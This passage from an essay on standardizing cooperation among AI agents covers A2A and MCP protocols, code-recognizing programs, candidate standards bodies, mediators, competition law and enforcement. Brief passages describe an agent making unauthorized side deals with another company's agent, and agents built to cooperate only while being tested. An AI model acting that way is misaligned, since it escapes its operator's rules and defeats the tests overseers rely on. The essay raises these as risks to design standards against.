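| AP2 | Proof that a payment was authorized | Whether the purchase was a good deal |

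An A2A exchange starts with an Agent Card, a file in which an agent lists its skills, addresses and required security checks. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The first agent either answers immediately or opens a task, which can be in progress, waiting for more information, completed, failed, canceled or rejected, among other states. A supplier's agent could therefore reject an order in a form that every A2A client understands, but the protocol doesn't specify when it should.

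None of this provides for conditional commitments, such as a promise to cooperate if the other agent's code meets some test. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* builds its data model from six kinds of object, none of which is such a commitment: tasks, messages, agent cards, parts, artifacts (the results of a task) and extensions. Where the specification says that agents can "negotiate", it means that they can agree on whether to exchange text, files or structured data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also points out that the parties need additional arrangements to establish legally what their agents may do.

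The protocols don't specify how to divide the gains from cooperation either. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes using A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, but acknowledges that the A2A specification doesn't define either process. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that nothing in MCP or A2A guarantees an efficient result, or even one that leaves each party no worse off than it would be without a deal.

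Developers could add such rules through A2A's extensions. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and if it marks one as required, both sides must understand it before they proceed. UCP already uses this mechanism for checkouts. Albayaydh and Zhao propose something similar for bargaining, with a fixed sequence of offers and a checker that examines each message before the other agent sees it. In their tests, each of two language models reached agreement in all 30 of its trials when following the fixed sequence, compared with about 97% and 93% in unstructured conversation, so the gain was small.

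A second test used an auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did so in every trial and the other in only 3.3%, though its bids were close. Making honesty the best strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will be honest. In a third test, three agents tried to divide resources fairly, and only 4.2% of trials produced a usable result. Developers would have good reason to wait for better results before requiring such rules everywhere.

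Albayaydh and Zhao nevertheless see a danger in waiting, because if the protocols don't address strategy, whatever language models happen to do will become standard practice. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* makes a related argument about rules for collective decisions. It estimated in mid-2026 that extensions could fill much of the gap in these rules within 6 to 12 months, and urged researchers to propose designs before improvised ones became established. Developers who wait may therefore let an informal standard become entrenched instead of keeping every option open.

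### Programs that recognize each other by code

Copy-matching programs have an extreme network effect. Suppose 100 developers use identical copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and every program meets every other once. Each gets 297 points, or 3 per partner. A developer who changes one character gets only 99, or 1 per partner, because the changed program and the old ones defect against each other. By comparison, a typist who switches to a new keyboard may be slow for a few weeks, but other people don't penalize the switch.

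An ordinary converter can translate messages between two systems without altering either, but it won't help if a program examines its partner's code. The program will find the converter's code included and fail to recognize the partner.

Programs that test behavior can escape much more easily, because a developer can add a new scheme without giving up the old one. Return to the 100 systems that get 1 per partner under the old scheme and 1.5 under the new. A program that supports both can use the new scheme with partners that also support both, and the old scheme with everyone else. If *k* other systems support both, it gets

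99 + 0.5*k*

A system that upgrades alone keeps its 99, and each further upgrade benefits everyone who has already upgraded. If a system loses 5 points by supporting both schemes, upgrading is worthwhile once 11 others have done it, instead of 40 as before. This works only if systems still using the old scheme accept upgraded ones.

A2A already does this for message formats. An Agent Card can list several addresses in order of preference, with the protocol version each one uses. A client indicates which version it is using, and the server returns a specific error if it doesn't support that version.

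Developers could also make a change conditional on others making it. A program could use the old scheme until it finds the same upgrade in the code of at least 40 other programs, then switch. No developer would have to switch first without knowing whether others would follow. Typists and modem buyers couldn't easily make such a promise, because nobody could check it. Copy-matching programs can do it only if their first version contains the instruction, since adding it later changes the text and the copies no longer match. How easily developers can leave a scheme therefore depends partly on what they write in the first version.

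A2A's design makes it difficult for agents to base cooperation on each other's code. One of its guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. A signed Agent Card lets a client check that nobody has altered the agent's description, but it doesn't prove that the agent runs any particular program. Programs that rely on reading code would need an extension that supplies the code or a trusted inspector's report on it. Companies that chose A2A partly to keep their systems private might refuse to use such an extension.

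Selection rules are also harder to replace than schemes. In the example with 100 systems, everyone gains once the change is complete. But if the Scheduling Game's principals have always met in slot 1, any move toward slot 2 leaves principal 1 worse off, so principal 1 will oppose the change even if it's free, certain and simultaneous. Version lists and conditional upgrades can't resolve this conflict of interest. Developers who expect to revise a selection rule could give it an expiry date before they know whom it will favor.

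### What would settle when to standardize

A simple calculation shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose the 100 systems could all adopt the old scheme today and get 99 each per year. If they instead wait a year to find out whether a scheme worth 1.5 per partner exists, they spend that year split evenly between two incompatible schemes and get 49 each. The table shows each system's total over five years.

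| Policy | A better scheme appears | No better scheme appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the old scheme now and keep it | 495 | 495 |
| Wait a year, then adopt the best scheme | 643 | 445 |
| Adopt the old scheme now and replace it after a year if a better one appears, at a cost of 20 | 673 | 495 |

If the choice is permanent, waiting is better when the chance of a better scheme is above about 25%. If the systems can all change together and each loses less than 50 points by doing so, adopting a standard now is better whatever that chance is. These payoffs are invented, but developers could estimate the real ones.

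The effort needed to change protocols may be the easiest to study. In July 2027, a year after MCP dropped sessions, researchers could measure how many active servers still depend on them. They could also count the A2A systems that still use versions older than 1.0. If most operators have moved with little trouble, developers can be bolder about settling the parts of a standard on which nobody's interests conflict. If many old systems remain because nobody maintains them, developers should be more cautious. Neither measurement would show whether companies would accept a change that reduced their share of the gains. To learn that, researchers would have to find a protocol revision that hurt some users and see whether those users adopted it.

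Developers also need to know how fast the schemes are improving and how often independently built agents fail to cooperate today, since the failure rate determines how much is lost by waiting a year. In 2026, researchers were still correcting basic results about programs a few lines long, which suggests that it's too early to require one particular scheme. It is much safer to agree now on how programs announce which versions they support, because every later change will depend on it.

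## Who could set a standard

Even a rule for how programs announce their versions needs somebody to write it and persuade others to follow it. The leading AI developers could do this together, as could the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP and A2A, an older standards body, a government, or a company whose platform hosts other people's agents. Developers could also hand the decision to a neutral program, which game theorists call a mediator.

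A body that sets a standard needs broad reach, because if the standard covers only one company or country, everyone else's agents can still clash with it. It also needs technical competence, since specialists have misjudged cooperative programs of only a few lines. It must be able to act before an informal standard takes hold, and it needs some way to verify that developers run the programs they publish. It should also be neutral over who gains, because selection rules shift payoffs between parties. The ratings below are rough judgments.

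| Candidate | Reach | Technical competence | Speed | Power to verify | Neutrality over gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers jointly | Widely used models, few outsiders | High | Fast if interests match | Their own systems only | Low |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 305 members in several countries | High on messaging | Months | Little so far | Mixed |
| IETF and W3C | Worldwide | High on networks and the Web | Often years | Little | Fairly high |
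| ISO/IEC | Most countries, including the US and China | Mixed | About three years | Through outside certifiers | Fairly high |
| US government (NIST) | Mainly the US | High on security and testing | Months for guidance | Little, as its guidance is voluntary | Higher between companies than between countries |
| Large platforms | Agents they host | High | Fast | Strong | Low |
| Mediator program | Anyone who delegates to it | Depends on its builder | Immediate once built | Strong, as it acts itself | Depends on its selection rule |

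### Committees and markets

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling on a standard. In a committee, the parties negotiate until one gives way, and nobody commits to a design before then. In a market, each party can commit to its own design and hope that the others follow. In Farrell and Saloner's model, committees coordinate more often than markets but more slowly, and they still do better even allowing for the delay. A hybrid, in which the parties negotiate but can also break off and commit to a design, does better still.

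To illustrate, suppose two developers each get 3 if both adopt the selection rule it prefers, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they commit to different ones. Each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%. In the market, each developer decides every round whether to commit or wait. In the committee, each decides whether to insist or give way, and they toss a coin if both give way at once. If each randomizes so that neither can gain by changing its behavior, the results are:

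| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with a common rule | 100% | 48% |
| Average number of rounds | 10 | 1.1 |
| Average payoff to each developer | 1.05 | 0.96 |

The committee does slightly better, but the delay loses nearly half the value of an immediate agreement. A coin toss at the start would give each developer 2 on average. The delay depends heavily on how much the developers disagree. If the two rules gave them 2.1 and 1.9 instead of 3 and 1, the committee would need only about 1.2 rounds.

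*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes such a committee as a war of attrition, in which the party that holds out longest wins. Holding out has some value if it helps the better proposal win, but an immediate random choice can sometimes do better. A neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. That favors a body with a chair or arbitrator who has no stake in the result.

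The best evidence on these delays comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial. He measured commercial interest by the share of participants from private companies. In drafts of the study, his estimates ranged from 5 to 8 extra days for each percentage-point rise in this share. The share grew by 30 points during the 1990s, so a typical standard took seven or eight months longer.

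These are correlations, and some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In one draft, Simcoe found that standards that took longer were later cited more. But the effect was larger for standards more likely to connect with companies' proprietary technology. A selection rule for AI agents would be an extreme case, because its purpose is to determine what each side gets. Proposals from academics and nonprofits also took three to six months longer at the IETF, which is discouraging for program games, since much of the theory comes from universities.

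### The companies that build the agents

Leading developers can move quickly when they want the same thing. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display interactive charts and forms inside a conversation. The extension launched on January 26, 2026, less than seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation did. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it. But the extension, like MCP's move away from sessions, didn't change anyone's share of a deal.

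A few developers acting alone would also have little authority over the rest. They could build a scheme into their own models, but customers can add instructions that change how an agent bargains, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Other developers might suspect the scheme favored the developers who wrote it.

The Agentic AI Foundation offers a broader forum. It grew from 146 members in February 2026 to 305 in October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Its membership terms give different members very different amounts of influence:

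| Membership | Dues for companies already in the Linux Foundation | Influence on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | Guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominates candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | Takes part in working groups and nominates people for committees |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote or board seat |

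The eight founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they pay at least $2.8 million. The tier is full, so a new company can't buy a guaranteed seat. Each Platinum member also has one representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposed projects. According to an unofficial copy of the foundation's project rules, a project needs votes from more than half the committee (five of eight) and then the Governing Board's approval.

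These votes decide which projects the foundation hosts, but they don't directly determine what a specification contains, because projects such as MCP have their own maintainers and procedures. The Technical Committee's meetings are open to observers, and Nalley reports that members at every level can join the working groups. Still, several of the companies deciding whether to host a cooperation protocol would have agents that have to use it.

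The foundation has set up seven working groups, which cover identity and trust, accuracy and reliability, workflows, agentic commerce, security and privacy, observability, and governance and regulation. None is named for cooperation rules, although the commerce group could easily face the question of how agents should divide a deal. The hosted projects don't cover cooperation rules either. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) describes the four latest as dealing with connections to model providers, reusable guidance for agents, training environments, and isolated places to run tasks.

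Researchers could try to fill the gap themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* lists coordination and governance among the areas a project may improve, and asks for a realistic plan for the next 6 to 12 months. A university can join free as an Associate and propose a working group, but it can't vote on the proposal. The group could start with a shared set of test programs and leave until later the selection rules, on which members' interests conflict.

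### Older standards bodies

The IETF has the most open process. *Governance, Process, And Getting Things Done*, a guide to standards organizations, explains that the IETF has no formal membership. Individuals take part and decide by rough consensus. A company therefore can't buy a vote, but it can pay more people to attend, which is what Simcoe's ratio measured.

The IETF's current AI work deals with narrower problems than cooperation. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two of its groups. One is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training. The other is working on cryptographic proof of which automated program is visiting a website. The first group deliberately leaves out enforcement and doesn't check whether AI systems respect publishers' wishes. A cooperation standard couldn't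 leave out verification as easily.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the Web. Most of its working groups are open to any member. One of its community groups discusses how agents find, identify and work with each other. Community groups can publish proposals, but these don't become W3C standards unless a formal working group takes them up.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. This gives the process official standing in many countries, but an ISO standard typically takes about three years, longer than MCP's maintainers took to adopt and then abandon its session design. ISO leaves product certification to independent certifiers. Developers could use them to check agents, but somebody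 would first have to write a test.

These bodies could divide the work. The IETF could specify how one program proves which code it runs, and ISO and IEC could specify how an inspector tests it. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than people might expect, and names half a dozen other organizations working on AI standards. But dividing the work lets each body leave cooperation rules to another, and none of this work appears to address them.

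### What governments have done so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards and community-maintained open-source protocols, and to fund research into agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry's work, so NIST planned to help others set standards rather than impose its own.

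Its later publications follow that plan. A February paper on identity and authorization drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out the resulting principles. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Agents should also leave a record of their actions that they can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

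On October 16, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these practices are also voluntary. By then, the Center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

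Both documents would help a body that set rules for when agents should cooperate and how they should divide the gains, though neither sets such rules itself. A permanent record of actions could show whether an agent kept to a protocol. The incident practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorized communications and financial transactions among the examples. If an agent broke its operator's rules by making a side deal with another company's agent, that could therefore count as a control incident.

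Governments have powers that NIST isn't using here. They can require a standard in the systems they buy, and a legislature can make one compulsory. The European Union often combines law with voluntary standards. Under its AI Act, a product that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet certain legal duties. A similar law could give developers a strong reason to follow a cooperation standard. But legislators would then have to decide whose idea of a fair division to recognize, and a poor choice could be much harder to reverse once it was part of the law.

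### Platforms that make the rules for their guests

A company that hosts other people's agents can set a standard without others' agreement, because it can refuse to admit agents that don't follow its protocol. If it runs the agents on its own computers, it also knows which code is running, so it can solve the verification problem that most other candidates can't.

Huawei has this kind of power over apps on its HarmonyOS phones. After Huawei adopted A2A for its assistant, Tencent's WeChat became one of the first major apps to connect with that assistant and with other phone makers' assistants. The Agentic AI Foundation says users can now start WeChat messages and calls through an AI assistant, with two separate authorizations. A committee could have recommended this connection without any company adopting it.

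The weakness of platforms is that they may not be neutral. Suppose the payoffs of the two principals in the earlier example, which satisfy u₁ + 2u₂ = 6, are in dollars, and the platform takes 10% of their total. It earns $0.60 under the utilitarian rule, $0.45 under Nash's rule and $0.40 under the egalitarian rule. Unless principal 2 would go elsewhere, the platform therefore has a reason to choose the utilitarian rule, which leaves principal 2 with nothing. The conflict of interest is worse if the platform's own agents also buy or sell there.

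A platform also has no power beyond its own service. When an agent on one cloud service negotiates with an agent on another, neither host can impose its protocol on both, so the two companies again face a game like the Scheduling Game.

### A neutral mediator

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed another approach in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator is a reliable program that offers to act on behalf of the players. It publishes in advance how it will act for each group of players that might accept. Players are free to decline and act for themselves.

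In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs from earlier, this gives the following results:

| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

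Delegating never gives player 1 less than defecting does, and it gives 2 points more if player 2 also delegates. Neither player has to read the other's code or write a compatible program. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in several kinds of game, mediators can support agreements that remain stable even if several players leave together.

A mediator lets AI developers keep their code secret from each other. It also takes the actions itself, so nobody has to check whether a partner runs the program it published, although everyone has to trust the mediator. That trust could come from publishing the mediator's code and having an inspector confirm that this code is running. A mediator works only where it can carry out the action, such as booking a meeting or transferring money.

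A mediator still needs a selection rule. In the Scheduling Game, it could toss a coin between slots 1 and 2 if both principals delegate, so each averages 2. If only principal 2 delegates, it could choose slots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, which holds principal 1 to an average of 3/7. This gives both a strong reason to delegate. But the principal who delegated could average as little as 1/7 while the mediator punishes the other, so some principals may prefer a mediator that punishes less harshly.

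Competition between mediators would bring back the original problem. If two developers delegate to different mediators of the kind in the table, each mediator has only one client and defects, and each developer gets 1. Mediators could recognize each other, but then somebody would have to set a standard for mediators. Mediation therefore works best where one institution already serves everyone, such as a payment network or an exchange.

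### What competition law allows

Competitors who agree on how their agents cooperate may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A rule about how programs announce their versions is ordinary technical work, but if two sellers agree that each one's agent will keep its price at $8 whenever the other does the same, that is an agreement on price, whether people or programs carry it out.

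Most cooperation standards would fall between these two cases. The safest standard would cover only proving identity, checking code and handling failures, and would let each buyer and seller negotiate their own terms. A standard could also exclude dealings between competitors that sell the same product. Programs can't always tell whether their principals are competitors, though, so developers would have to supply that information.

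The law also expects standards bodies to follow fair procedures. The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows why. Makers of steel conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential US electrical code. They recruited about 230 new members to attend the standards association's annual meeting, and the plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The court rejected the defense that they were immune from an antitrust claim because they were trying to influence legislation, even though many governments routinely copied the code into law.

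A 2004 US law gives some protection to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. Courts weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm, and a body that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages instead of triple. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover agreements on prices. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can participate, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is on fair terms.

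For a cooperation standard, balance would mean giving votes to buyers, sellers and people outside the agreement, as well as developers. The Agentic AI Foundation has banks and retailers among its members, but eight technology and finance companies hold the guaranteed seats. The foundation could add an independent panel to review any proposal that affects how parties divide gains, with appeals going to someone the members don't employ.

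Newer laws deal specifically with shared pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an unlawful agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt a price or commercial term that such an algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is any method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law also makes it easier for a plaintiff's case to survive the first stage in court.

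A mediator that sets prices for rival sellers would fit that definition closely. A program that reads a rival's source code before setting a price might fit it too, but the law doesn't define "competitor data", so courts would have to decide. A platform that makes sellers' agents accept the prices its protocol produces would be at particular risk of violating the ban on coercion.

Federal law may be more permissive when companies make no agreement with each other. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels didn't violate the Sherman Act merely by each licensing the same pricing software. By that reasoning, sellers who independently chose the same obvious program might escape liability. Adopting it through a standards body would leave minutes, votes and emails as evidence of an agreement. Competition law thus gives companies a reason to converge informally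 in the cases where outsiders most need an open procedure.

### Reach between the United States and China

A worldwide standard for agents would have to cover American and Chinese companies. Standards for the messages agents exchange have begun to do so without a treaty. Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026, according to its announcement. Alibaba followed in August and Ant Group in October. The foundation also planned a conference in China for September.

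But their influence is limited. Gold members share one elected board seat, which a representative of the Canadian company Shopify took in January. All eight companies with guaranteed seats are American. Chinese companies might accept this arrangement for message formats but reject a rule from the same body about how their agents should bargain with American ones.

Official documents suggest that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government would readily defer to a body the other controls. NIST says its initiative aims to make agents trustworthy and compatible while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October, but only as a non-voting Associate. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for dialogue on standards through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, whose members are governments or national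 bodies.

ISO and IEC may therefore have the best claim to be neutral between the two countries. Both countries' national bodies vote on AI standards there, and neither has a veto. A draft standard passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO and IEC work slowly, but that matters less for a selection rule that companies expect to keep for many years than for a message format that engineers revise every few months.

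Trade restrictions complicate joint work but don't rule it out. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which restricts what American companies may share with it. After companies complained that they were withdrawing from standards meetings, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in 2022 letting them release certain technology to listed companies for standards work. Published specifications generally fall outside the controls. Verification is harder, because either government might refuse to let an inspector from the other country examine the code an agent is running. Both sides would therefore probably need an inspector, or an inspection method, that each could check for itself.

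### Signs of real authority

The share of real encounters in which both agents follow a body's standard is a better measure of its authority than its membership. This share can be much lower than the share of agents that comply. If agents meet at random, both sides comply in only 9% of encounters when 30% of agents comply, and in 49% when 70% do. Researchers should also count how often developers override the standard when a deal is valuable.

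Conformance tests are the next sign to look for. Nalley mentions them among the proposals for making MCP connections secure, and the Agentic AI Foundation promises Gold members early access to "conformance programs" (*Members*). Testing whether an agent sends valid messages is fairly easy, but testing whether it cooperates would require running it against many partners, including a defector, a partner with a different selection rule, and an upgraded version of a program it already accepts. The standards body should keep some of these partners secret, because developers could otherwise build agents that cooperate only during the test. It would also need to confirm that the deployed agent is the one it tested.

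The standard then needs consequences for breach that outweigh the gain from cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer who secretly runs a defector gains 1 point per encounter. Suppose inspectors catch 1% of such encounters, and the other agents then refuse to cooperate with the developer for *N* encounters. Each of those encounters costs the developer 2 points, so cheating doesn't pay if

0.01 × 2 × *N* > 1, which means *N* > 50

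If inspectors caught 10%, excluding the developer for more than five encounters would be enough. A body with weak inspection can therefore compensate with long exclusions. But long exclusions are dangerous if the body sometimes punishes an honest developer for a software fault, which is one reason to have an appeals process.

The Agentic AI Foundation doesn't yet have a cooperation rule to enforce. If it adopts one, the clearest evidence of its authority would come if it excluded a Platinum member's agents for breaking it and other members, including that company's customers, stopped cooperating with those agents.
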